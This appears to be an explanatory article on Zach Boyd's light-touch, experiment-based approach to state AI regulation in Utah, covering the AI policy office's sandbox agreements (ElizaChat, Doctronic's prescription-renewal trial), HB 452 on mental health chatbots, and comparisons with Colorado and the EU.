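# Zach Boyd's case for light-touch, learning-based state AI regulation

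## Who is Zach Boyd, and what can Utah's AI office do?

Zach Boyd is an applied mathematician who has directed Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, since 2024. The office's staff study how people and companies in Utah use AI, advise the Legislature, and can sign a contract that relaxes a state rule for one company for a limited time. Boyd argues that a state should use powers like these to try out AI under supervision, then pass narrow rules based on what it learned. The main alternative is a comprehensive framework, a law that sets duties for AI systems across many industries, such as the act Colorado passed in 2024.

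State legislators introduced 1,000 AI bills across the fifty states in their 2025 sessions, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025), which recommends Utah's "light-touch" strategy to other states. That phrase often appears alongside Boyd's name, though other people use it more than he does.

Boyd is on long-term leave from Brigham Young University (BYU), where he teaches applied and computational mathematics. His research group applies machine learning and mathematical modeling to the social sciences, including psychology, economics and social networks. Before joining BYU, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and a research associate at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Meet the Staff* page. His biography there lists no earlier job in law or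 regulation.

As director, Boyd advises legislators and negotiates with companies. KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* covers a September 2026 hearing at which he told a committee that his office did not recommend an "extinction threat plan" for the state because the capabilities were "not there right now". He added that lawmakers could consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report what their systems can do. In negotiations, he works out terms that the company, the agency that regulates its industry and his own office can all sign.

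### What the 2024 law set up

Both jobs come from SB 149, which became the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). Published accounts date the office to March, May or July 2024, depending on which event they count from. Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill in March, as StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab* notes. The chapter took effect on May 1, and state leaders publicly launched the office on July 8. The head of the Department of Commerce, Margaret Busse, appoints the director.

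SB 149 also placed duties on businesses that have no dealings with Boyd's office. A company cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI. Certain licensed professionals must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, and other businesses, such as telemarketers, must say so when a customer asks.

At the launch, Busse gave the office three aims: foster innovation, protect the public, and observe and learn. The office's *Policy Work* page now puts learning first because "We cannot regulate what we do not yet understand." In practice, the office pursues these aims with two tools. One is a study program that officials usually call the learning lab. The other is a regulatory sandbox, through which it can temporarily relax some legal rules while a company tests a product under supervision. Confusingly, the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* gives the sandbox's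 legal name as the "Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory" too.

### The learning lab

KSL's *'Trust in technology'* reports how Boyd described the learning lab at the launch. The office picks issues that merit "sustained scrutiny" and brings together academics, business leaders and advocates for the public to develop policy proposals.

Under the Act, the office works in a yearly cycle. It sets a "learning agenda", a short list of the AI questions it intends to study. It may consult state agencies, industry, Utah universities and others when choosing the questions, and it must consult businesses and other stakeholders about possible regulation. Before November 30 each year, it reports to the Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee on the next agenda, the lab's findings, the agreements it has signed with companies, and any legislation it recommends. The office can only recommend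 changes to general law, and the Legislature is free to ignore its advice.

So far the Legislature has mostly listened to the office. The first agenda, in 2024, dealt with mental health chatbots and informed a 2025 law, HB 452. The 2025 agenda dealt with provenance, the problem of telling authentic images and recordings from AI-generated ones. Staff looked at which technical labels hold up in ordinary use and found that some are lost in a screenshot. They warned that mandating the wrong method would lock in a false sense of security. Those findings informed HB 276 (2026), a law on deepfakes and digital provenance.

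The office's 2026 agenda covers health care, liability and AI agents. In health care, staff are identifying which existing rules apply to AI and where providers cannot tell what applies. On liability, they are asking whether the developer, the business that deployed the system, the professional who relied on it, or the user should be responsible for harm. They are also examining how far existing contract and agency law can cover AI agents, which are systems that book, buy or move money on someone's behalf.

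Boyd told Government Technology, in *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, that good advice had been "shockingly easy" to come by, so the state did not have to pay outside experts. But people with a stake in the outcome have the most reason to offer free advice, and the Act leaves the office to balance their views. The office says it wants to hear from community members, researchers, lawyers and companies, but the statute does not guarantee any of them a seat.

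### How a mitigation agreement works

The office's other tool is the mitigation agreement, a contract that gives one company temporary relief from specific state rules in return for safeguards and data. As Boyd described it in July 2024, a company may want to do something new that is legally unclear, or illegal "because of laws that were written 50 years ago". The office and the relevant regulator then arrange a temporary deployment, during which the state gathers preliminary data. At the end, the state can make "smart, permanent policy".

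The steps below come from the Act, as amended in 2026, and the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a guide for health care applicants.

1. The company applies. It must show that it has the skill and the money to run the test, that consumers may gain more than they stand to lose, that it can watch for harm and limit it, and that the test is no larger or longer than the risks justify. A health care company starts with a proposal of two to ten pages. It follows with one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside reviewers examine, and then hands over a working demonstration that the office's staff try to break.
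2. The parties agree on a safety plan. The contract must set limits on the product's use (the number of users, for example, or the places where the company may offer it), the safeguards, and what the company has to tell its users.
3. The contract names the relief. This can be an exemption, a cap on fines, a "cure period" in which the company may fix a violation before any penalty, or a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for a company that follows the agreed standards. Every other law still applies.
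4. The company shares data. It reports every month on performance and harmful events, and meets the office to discuss them. The office also expects a public report each quarter. That report should give the rate at which human reviewers disagreed with the AI, set against the rate at which human reviewers disagree with one another.
5. The relief expires. The first term may not exceed 12 months, and the office may grant up to two extensions of 12 months each, so three years is the ceiling. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason.
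6. The trial feeds into advice on a permanent rule. By the end of the eleventh month the company files an annual report, in which it can ask for an extension or argue for a change in the law.

Boyd cannot do any of this alone. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign, and in most cases so far that agency has been the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement also cannot change a rule for everyone, which takes either the Legislature or the agency's own rulemaking. The relief covers only state enforcement, so customers can still sue and federal law still applies.

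The weak point is that most of the data comes from the company being tested. The Act requires the office to audit every participant regularly, and the office says it verifies the key figures. But its small staff may limit how thorough those audits can be. The staff page lists nine people, including a consultant and a law student on an internship, and the same team also has to review applications, negotiate contracts and run the learning lab.

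### ElizaChat, the first agreement

The office announced its first mitigation agreement on December 2, 2024. The agreement was with ElizaChat, a Utah company developing a chatbot that schools could offer teenagers for conversations about relationships, emotions and personal goals.

ElizaChat had designed its product to avoid therapy, which requires a license in Utah. But a generative chatbot composes its replies as it goes, so nobody can fully predict them. Boyd told KUER in *Utah's AI office laid out mental health best practices* that the company worried the bot might "accidentally go outside of the box". A teenager could steer an ordinary conversation about a breakup into something only a licensed therapist may handle, and the company would then have unintentionally broken the licensing law.

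The agreement gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct any such lapse. This relief was modest, because the agreement did not permit the bot to practice therapy.

In return, ElizaChat agreed to share data with the state and follow a safety plan. TechBuzz News (2024) published the announcement, which sets out the main terms. ElizaChat needed a protocol for passing severe cases to trusted adults. If a conversation crossed into therapy, ElizaChat had to connect the user with a licensed therapist. It would start with trusted testers, including the office's own staff, and add users gradually. Consumer protection law still applied in full.

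The results are hard to judge. The office's *ElizaChat* page describes a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent, and lists what the pilot evaluates, including how well the bot spots signs of risk and how reliably it hands serious cases to people. The page has no figures on these measures and no end date. Boyd said in 2025 that the shared data had been educational for his office. ElizaChat's chief executive, Dave Barney, wrote in one of the office's *Testimonials* that the contract let his company explore products "without fear of regulatory risk". Both men signed up to the arrangement and had reason to like it, and their remarks don't cover how often the bot strayed or whether the company ever needed its 30 days.

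In Utah's first case, the permanent rule also arrived before the trial was over, the opposite of the order Boyd had described. HB 452, the chatbot law, was in force by May 2025, about five months after the announcement and months before the agreement's first term ended. The office credits the law to its research and its talks with stakeholders, which is plausible, but the pilot can't have contributed much data by then.

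### More agreements, and wider powers

The sandbox is open to any industry, but medicine has come to dominate it. Government Technology reported an agreement with Dentacor on AI in dental care in May 2025, and another with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions. Legion Health and August AI followed with prescription-renewal pilots, Nolla Health with one in acne care, and Expect Fitness with one in physical therapy. Including ElizaChat, at least seven such companies had joined by late 2026. The office announced its latest group, along with outside evaluators, in October 2026 (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). That month it also signed contracts with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more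 healthcare processes* (2026).

The newer agreements allow much more than a grace period for accidents. One allows Nolla Health's software to diagnose mild acne and recommend creams and gels for it. In the first stage, two independent physicians approve every prescription.

The office's powers have also grown under HB 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on May 6, 2026. The law raised the maximum number of extensions from one to two and wrote the regular audits into statute. It let courts, public schools and universities, and local governments take part in agreements over their own rules. It also created the joint interpretation agreement, in which the office and a regulator put in writing how an existing law applies to a company's product. This may be enough for a firm that is only unsure whether its product is legal.

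HB 320 also removed two important requirements. Under the 2024 text, when choosing participants, the office had to consider how useful a company's technology would be to the learning agenda. It also had to set benchmarks with each participant and assess the outcomes. The office still sets benchmarks in its agreements and publishes a learning agenda, but the law no longer requires it to choose trials for what the state could learn from them, which is the purpose Boyd gave for the trials.

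The law's sections on agreements expire on July 1, 2027, according to bill data from the Utah Legislature (2026). Unless legislators renew them, the authority for a 12-month agreement signed in October 2026 will lapse about three months before the agreement ends.

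## Why does Boyd prefer narrow rules to a comprehensive AI law?

Boyd objects to a comprehensive AI law mainly because of timing. He thinks a state that writes general AI rules now will probably get them wrong, because the technology is still changing and regulators don't yet understand how each industry uses it. He gave these reasons in a Pluribus News interview, *Q&A*, in late November 2024. At the time, legislators in several states were proposing laws against algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

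### His argument in 2024

"Some states," Boyd said, want to turn AI into "basically a regulated industry", which he called "premature and kind of overreach at this stage".

One reason is that existing law already covers much of the harm. The interviewer told Boyd that lawmakers elsewhere wanted to move fast because AI was already screening résumés and setting rents. Boyd was sympathetic, but replied that job discrimination is already illegal: "The places they're trying to regulate are already regulated." An employer who turns people away because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program does the sorting. Utah's 2024 Act similarly stops companies from blaming their AI. But discrimination law depends heavily on complaints, and a rejected applicant who never learns that software ranked her has little reason to complain. Boyd did not address that problem in the interview.

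Boyd also thinks AI is too young for a comprehensive law. As a scientist, he said, he worried about "killing the baby in the cradle", since AI is "very immature compared to what it's becoming". A rule that suits the chatbots of 2024 could block a better product in 2026. But AI may well look immature in 2030 compared with what comes next, so a legislature can't use immaturity alone to decide when to stop waiting.

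Boyd also prefers narrow rules because a small agency can know only so much. He said his staff were "learning to be regulators" and did not want to "govern hundreds of industries that we don't really understand". They chose mental health partly because they could finish the work before the next legislative session. Yet he said the office was also considering a general safe harbor for AI developers who met responsible standards. Somebody would have to decide what responsible conduct means in each of those hundreds of industries, so his worry about broad duties for companies ought to apply equally to broad protection for them.

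Finally, Boyd believes narrow studies can keep pace with the technology. He expected a typical one to take two to four months, and said that if recommendations take a year and a half, the industry has already moved on. The first study met his target, beginning on July 1, 2024, with Boyd's slides for legislators, the State of Utah's *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024), dated October 16. The resulting law took effect in May 2025, about ten months after the study began.

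The slides also rank the state's options. The default is "no action" while the office observes and learns. The office then considers clarifying existing statutes, and proposes new legislation only after that.

Boyd doesn't think waiting is always safe. He cites social media, which he said "got so big that now it's really, really hard to govern". He made the same comparison the same month in Utah News Dispatch's *As AI in mental health evolves, one states wants to regulate it* (2024), saying Utah did not want to repeat the mistake of letting a technology advance so far before anyone thought about how to legislate for it. In 2025 he told Government Technology that he wanted AI to mature "into something that we'll be comfortable with as a society".

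This fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because social media also looked young and hard to predict when legislators left it alone. Boyd answers that a state should watch closely and "intervene at the right time", but he gave no test for when that is. His approach therefore depends on whether the office notices a problem early and the Legislature acts on its advice.

Boyd didn't name a state in the interview, and he doesn't mention Colorado or the EU in his slides to legislators or his other print interviews. His description of a regulated industry fits both, but applying it to them is an inference.

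### What Colorado and the EU chose

Colorado's 2024 Act covered AI that helps make important decisions about people in areas such as employment, education, lending, housing, insurance and health care. According to lawyers' notes in PogoWasRight's *Colorado and Utah artificial intelligence laws*, the Act mainly required developers of these systems, and the "deployers" who use them in their businesses, to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. A company that completed a long list of compliance tasks earned a legal presumption in its favor.

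The EU AI Act, also from 2024, sorts systems by risk. According to the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, high-risk systems, including those in health care, must meet strict requirements for transparency and human oversight. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* says mental health applications count as high-risk and are reviewed before they reach the market and monitored afterwards. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* criticizes the Act for leaving commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT unregulated. Both accounts may be right if the high-risk category covers products sold for treatment but not general chatbots that people use for the same purpose. In that case, even a very broad law misses some of the tools people turn to for help.

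Supporters want duties like these in place before harm occurs. A duty of care applies whether or not anyone complains, so it can reach discrimination that its victims never notice. Supporters also fear that a state that waits will never catch up, a concern much like Boyd's about social media. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored Colorado's Act, said in Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026) that much of the Act grew out of his work on data privacy. He had sponsored Colorado's 2021 privacy law, the third comprehensive one in the country, and he estimated that 27 or 28 states had such laws by the time he spoke. He saw an early general law as something other states could follow.

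Neither framework's main duties are in force yet. Colorado's were due to start on February 1, 2026. In May 2025 legislators rejected amendments that would have removed the duty of reasonable care, exempted some smaller companies and delayed enforcement, as National Law Review's *Two New AI Laws, Two Different Directions (For Now)* (2025) reported. Governor Jared Polis had also asked for a delay, according to MultiState. The start date later moved to June 30, 2026 (Tech Times, *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30*, 2026). But on May 14, before that date, Colorado repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 26-189 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

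The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is narrower than the old one, which Colorado never implemented, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes. It still covers many industries, though. A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026), lists its main duties:

- Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what its known limits are and what kinds of data they trained it on.
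- Deployers must notify people before using the system to make an important decision about them.
- If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the system's part in it.
- That person can correct wrong data and ask for a "meaningful human review".

Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

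The EU has also postponed its duties for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Do the delays support Boyd?

They support him a little, mostly on his point about detail. SB 26-189 applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, and in August 2026 the attorney general's office was still asking the public whether that phrase should set a low or high threshold. The phrase is hard to define because it has to cover hiring, mortgages and hospital care. The new law also relies partly on existing law. When someone sues over AI under the state's anti-discrimination rules, it divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and most of its own duties concern notice, explanation and appeal. These duties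 fill the gap in Boyd's argument, because they ensure that a rejected applicant is told software was involved.

But delay is mainly evidence of political resistance. The technology sector and consumer advocates pushed for opposing changes in the 2025 amendments. In December 2025, a presidential executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force that could challenge state AI laws. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, writes that the order set the stage for a court challenge to Colorado's Act and that the state replaced the law in response. The argument has continued over the new rules. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months after the rules' final publication (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two allies asked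 for stronger rules.

There is also no way to tell whether a law that never took effect would have reduced discrimination or driven companies away. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, said in Kiowa County Press' *European Union AI regulation both model and warning US lawmakers experts say* that he believed the EU Act was one factor, though not the only one, in keeping European countries out of the top AI ranks. But the European evidence is thin, because the Act's high-risk duties have not taken effect and nobody can yet measure what they do. Boyd's fear that regulation could stifle AI early in its development remains a reasonable guess.

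### The mental health study

The Utah Office of AI Policy's first study, on AI in mental health, is the best example of what Boyd wants instead. The office's staff spoke with hundreds of people, including therapists, insurers, health systems and academics, and surveyed licensed professionals. About 5% of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, according to the office's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024). The staff also found in the research literature that some AI tools were safe and effective and others were not.

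Boyd summed up the results as three problems. People did not trust what companies did with their data and algorithms, which hurt honest businesses as well as consumers. Licensed therapists did not know how they were allowed to use AI. And it was unclear how the law applied to chatbots that offered the public something close to therapy.

The office proposed a separate remedy for each problem. It recommended new consumer protections for the first. It thought guidance would be enough for the second, and in April 2025 it published 54 pages on matters such as informed consent and how often a therapist should expect a tool to be wrong. The third problem was harder to address. Boyd told Utah News Dispatch that licensing chatbots as the state licenses therapists would run into "all kinds of technical and practical barriers" and interfere with emerging technologies. In his slides, he also rejected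 a ban because stifling innovation "may itself harm consumers". Vaile Wright, senior director at the American Psychological Association, said in Pluribus News' *Legislators move to rein in AI therapy* that the association did not want a complete ban either. Boyd proposed a safe harbor that would give companies "a presumption of non-negligence" if they could document good practice.

Much like Utah's law, Colorado's 2024 Act gave a company a presumption in its favor if it met a checklist of requirements. But Colorado's checklist applied to a new duty across many industries rather than to one product.

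### What HB 452 requires

The study led to HB 452, which the Legislature passed unanimously, according to *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (Cox and Busse, 2025). According to MultiState, the law covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist.

Some of the law's rules apply to every company that supplies such a chatbot. The company may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information, or what the user types, except for limited purposes such as certain research or passing data to a health care provider with the user's consent. It must label advertisements and may not use the conversation to choose them. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first conversation, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. The state's Division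 of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, but users have no right to sue under the law.

The safe harbor is optional. A company can write a detailed safety policy, follow it and file it with the division, which does not have to publish it. If someone then accuses the company of practicing therapy without a license, it can use the policy as an affirmative defense, which means it escapes liability if it proves it met the conditions. The National Law Review article describes the defense more broadly, as covering lawsuits over harm that a chatbot causes. The policy must explain how licensed therapists took part in development and how the company tests the product. It must also ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. KUER reported these last points as legal requirements for every product, but they are conditions of the defense.

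Comparing a chatbot with a human therapist is sensible, since therapists make mistakes too. The comparison is hard to check because it requires a good estimate of how often ordinary therapy harms people, and because the company does the testing under HB 452.

Boyd had earlier suggested a stricter approach. In July 2024 he told Fierce Healthcare (*Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*) that Utah would not authorize mental health chatbots until it had clinical evidence that they worked. In his October slides, he concluded that Utah should require evidence of safety and efficacy comparable to what it would expect of other devices. Under HB 452, a company that does not want the safe harbor doesn't have to file such evidence.

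### Benefits as well as risks

Boyd and Nina de Lacy, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, made a fuller case for this approach in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. They argue that regulators should weigh the benefits of mental health chatbots along with the risks, and should keep revising the rules as evidence comes in.

The benefits matter because half of US residents live in areas short of mental health professionals, according to Huntsman Mental Health Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*, which summarizes the commentary. The summary also reports that well-designed tools can reduce symptoms for some users, particularly those with mild or moderate conditions. A ban might also push people toward general-purpose chatbots, which de Lacy and Boyd consider riskier. They conclude that no government can get rid of such uses of AI altogether.

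Boyd thinks asking only about risk also favors the people who are best organized. In Utah's review, clinicians tended to stress harm, while people with mental illness often talked about access and independence. He said professional societies are active in politics but people with lived experience "are so easy to leave out". His staff therefore spoke with people in care facilities, adults living independently with mental illness, and parents of affected children.

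This is a good argument against a ban, and it helps explain why Utah chose a safe harbor, but it gives less support to the details of HB 452. The commentary draws on a review that Boyd's own office ran, so it is not an independent test of the law. The office's choice of target also matters if general-purpose chatbots are the riskier option. Fierce Healthcare reported in 2024 that the office aimed to regulate chatbots doing the work of licensed professionals, and not applications like ChatGPT.

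Abir Aldhalimi, of the Yale School of Medicine, makes the main criticism in a July 2026 article in *JMIR Mental Health* that compares laws and bills in Illinois, Utah, New York and Nevada. She argues that Utah's clinical safety measures are in effect voluntary because they are tied to an optional defense. To use the defense, companies must describe how mental health professionals took part in development, but the law doesn't define meaningful involvement, so a company could meet this requirement with very little. Companies that skip the defense don't have to describe any clinical involvement. She worries most about children and people with serious mental illness, whom a badly designed chatbot could hurt.

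A company that ignores the safe harbor still risks a case under Utah's licensing law, so it has a reason to write the policy. ElizaChat faced that risk when it sought an agreement with the office. But the incentive is strongest for products that come close to therapy. A company that markets its chatbot as general emotional support may see little risk of a licensing case, even if people in crisis use it.

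Aldhalimi's criticism is right about the weakest part of HB 452, but it isn't really an objection to narrow laws. New York's law on AI companions, chatbots that offer ongoing emotional support, is also narrow, yet it requires every operator to have a safety protocol that includes referring users to care when the system detects suicidal thoughts, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Utah could have made its safety measures compulsory without regulating any other industry. Instead, it mandated limits on data and advertising, which address the business model that people came to regret in social media.

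### HB 438, the companion bill that failed

In 2026 Utah legislators tried to go further with another targeted rule. HB 438, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have created an AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act, with penalties for harmful chatbot conversations with minors. Boyd had predicted in 2025 that legislators would look closely at AI companions. The bill was part of the state's "Pro-Human AI Initiative", according to KSL's *The trust factor* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, told the Deseret News (2026) that AI was already shaping children's lives and "the rules just haven't caught up".

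The bill failed after what KSL's *Rep. Kennedy* called "overwhelming opposition" from industry representatives. Chris Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a Utah policy group, saw the outcome as the state balancing public policy and economic dynamism. Fiefia's broader transparency bill, HB 286, failed the same year.

This result is awkward for Boyd's argument. His approach depends on the state stepping in before a product becomes too big to govern, but when the state tried to do so with a bill about one product and one group of users, industry opposition stopped it. The bill's failure also weakens the case for blaming the delays in Colorado on the breadth of its Act alone. Meanwhile, Colorado passed two targeted laws in 2026. One covers conversational AI services, and the other, as DHInsights reports, bars AI from providing therapy independently.

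## What did the AI prescription trial show about learning by experiment?

Boyd wants the state to run experiments because he thinks regulators move too slowly without them. "There is a real danger that as regulators, you're going to get stuck," he said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026). He wants companies to proceed without "waiting years and years" for the government, while the state still manages the risks to the public.

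Boyd gave an example from dentistry of a claim that an experiment could test. Dentacor, a Utah company that he said does "indigent dentistry", is testing software that reads dental X-rays. His hypothesis is that such software is now good enough for dental hygienists to take over some diagnosis and treatment planning from dentists. If the hygienist and the software agree, no dentist has to look at the case. The state could test this hypothesis by having dentists re-examine a sample of the cases on which the two agreed. Boyd reported no results in the interview, ten months after the agreement began.

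We can learn much more about Boyd's method from Doctronic's trial of prescription renewals. The state has published the contract and some results, and doctors have argued with Boyd's office about both.

### What Utah let Doctronic do

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Boyd, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the 12-month contract on October 23 and 24, 2025, and the service went live in January 2026. Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version.

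Utah normally requires a licensed professional to authorize a prescription renewal. The division agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic when the software authorizes one instead. It also agreed not to discipline the physician whose name goes on the renewal just for relying on the software. And it excused the software from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records for each patient.

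A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves who they are and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
3. The chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests.
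4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. If they don't, a Doctronic physician decides. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

The contract covers about 190 common drugs, including birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injectables, and the software may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

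Physicians check less as the trial goes on:

- **Phase one** covers the first 250 patients. A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two** covers the next 1,000 patients. The software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
- **Phase three** has no fixed end. Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed how it counts the 250. The office says in its FAQ that the old threshold was 250 prescriptions in total, although the contract counts patients, and one patient may need several drugs. Under the new, much stricter rule, each group of medications moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The contract sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, Doctronic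 needs at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before all of them can advance.

The contract lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but doesn't set a score that Doctronic has to reach. Under a later contract with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, physicians must agree with more than 98% of decisions in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

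Doctronic must report each month how many renewals the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints. It must also report any harm to patients when it learns of it.

### The results so far

In May 2026, the office released results from the trial's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* both give percentages but not the total number of renewals, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

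Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a physician. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals. They wanted more information, such as lab results, before approving the other 6 or so. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary, which left about 2 renewals that neither physician approved. Of the 28 referrals, physicians agreed with about 19 and thought about 9 were overly cautious.

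In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, Boyd said that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. The review that Fierce Healthcare describes can't show this, because a second physician looked only at renewals the first had held back. The second opinion could therefore raise the software's score but never lower it. To measure how often physicians agree with each other, two of them would have to review the same cases independently.

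After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to break the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

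### What the design can't show

The lack of reported harm is reassuring about phase one, but a physician was checking every renewal, so it is weak evidence about how safe the software would be alone.

The trial is also too small to rule out rare harms. If no patient in a group suffers a particular harm, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at about three divided by the number of patients, with 95% confidence. For 250 patients, that is about 1 in 83. If the next 1,000 patients were also unharmed, the limit would still be about 1 in 400, and harm at that rate would affect many people if the service became popular. These figures assume that somebody follows up with every patient, but the contract only requires Doctronic to report the harm it hears about.

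Patients whose condition has changed are a harder problem. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient has since developed kidney disease, become pregnant, or been told by a doctor to stop taking the drug. The chatbot asks about such changes, but some patients won't know or won't mention them. A physician who sees only what the chatbot collected could easily miss the same changes, and the two would then agree on a bad renewal.

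The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged much of this in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026). It noted that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that people who choose to use Doctronic may differ from other patients. But it decided against requiring health records. It argued that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too, since Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills without reaching the prescriber and busy clinics often approve renewals with little review. A strict requirement would also shut out many people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and write down their reasons if they refused both.

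This is a reasonable case for letting the trial continue. But the office also argued that records would add little because the drug list excluded the medicines for which records matter most. The same memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring current lab results before Doctronic renews certain blood thinners.

### The dispute with the medical board

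Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, found out about the trial only after it had gone live. Boyd attended the board's March meeting, where several members said the service amounted to practicing medicine without a license. The chair, Alan Smith, said he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

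In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately. The board argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check that the drug still works, the dose is still right and nothing new makes it dangerous. Without that check, a patient could spend months or years on the wrong treatment. The board also said that people with medical training should review all such proposals before launch.

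Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the head of the licensing division, refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They argued that the trial was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician was still checking every renewal. They added that the state could cancel the trial if it missed safety benchmarks, and invited the board to review the data and future proposals. The department separately told KUER that the law did not require it to consult the board.

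Boyd and Steinagel argued well against stopping phase one, but their argument was weaker on the board's concern about the later phases, when patients will get drugs before any physician has looked at the request.

The board was soon proved right about expertise. Sixteen days after the board's letter, the office's memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about drugs on the list. The experts who checked the list before launch had left flecainide on it. The memo also proposed regular physician visits for patients taking certain blood thinners, long-term prednisone or the diuretic chlorthalidone. It objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A trial can reveal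 such problems, but the state could have found these before January by consulting the board and reading the terms.

The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. The board now has a working group that meets with Boyd's staff about new proposals.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they were safe. The College wrote that the software's agreement with physicians is not enough to show safety, because the software could still miss important problems. It also warned of "automation bias", clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. This bias could affect the trial if the reviewing physicians see the software's recommendation before deciding.

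In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have asked for data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's own scientists conducted the only published study of its technology, which tested diagnosis.

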